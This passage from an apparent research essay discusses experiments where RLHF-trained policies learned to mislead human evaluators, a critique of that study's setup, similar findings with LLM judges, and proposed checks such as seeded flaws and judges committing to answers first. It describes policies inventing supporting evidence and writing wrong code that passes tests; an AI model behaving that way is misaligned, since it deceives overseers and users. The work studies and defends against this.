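| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

People approved of the trained policies' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the reading task, the policies learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, they wrote harder-to-read code that passed the tests people tended to write, even when the code was wrong.

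In the first row, people caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. In the earlier illustration, checkers with a 59% catch rate would have to read about 65% of the rewarded papers to keep the confounder exploit below the threshold. Checkers with a 35% catch rate could not keep it below the threshold even if they read every paper.

However, the experiment had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story, so they could reward a convincing argument but had no way to check it. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the right answer in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy answered with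 the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both models. They also switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking didn't return. The original result seems to depend on details of the setup as well as on the missing text.

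Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document. The reply has some merit, but their paper did not mention this design choice, and a policy that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to persuade. The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. Truncation was less severe in the programming task, where it affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions, so it probably explains less of that result.

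The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to how experts with enough time and information would perform. But many checks of research papers resemble the flawed setup more than the corrected one, so checkers need the code and logs as well as the finished paper. The policy also needs the tools and data to do the research properly, or making up results may be the only way to raise its score.

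More recent work has found the same pattern with LLM judges, though without human evaluators. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes policies that learned to produce plausible wrong answers when the judge had no correct answer to compare them with. Using stronger judges, combining judges, or instructing them to recompute the answer did not remove the problem. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before grading nearly did, reducing the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%.

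Before reading a research plan, checkers could read its goal and write down which comparison, controls and sample a sound study would need, even though a research question rarely has a single correct answer they could work out in advance. This would give them some protection against the plan's framing. Nobody seems to have tested this on research plans, and it would work best for design flaws that checkers can anticipate from the question.

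Developers can also measure whether human checkers catch fewer flaws as a run progresses. At regular intervals, they could take papers in the policy's current style, add a flaw to each, and mix them into the sample that people check. With 40 such papers in each round, a fall in the catch rate from 59% to 35% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The added flaws would need to include subtle ones, because a policy that has learned to hide its mistakes will not leave obvious ones.
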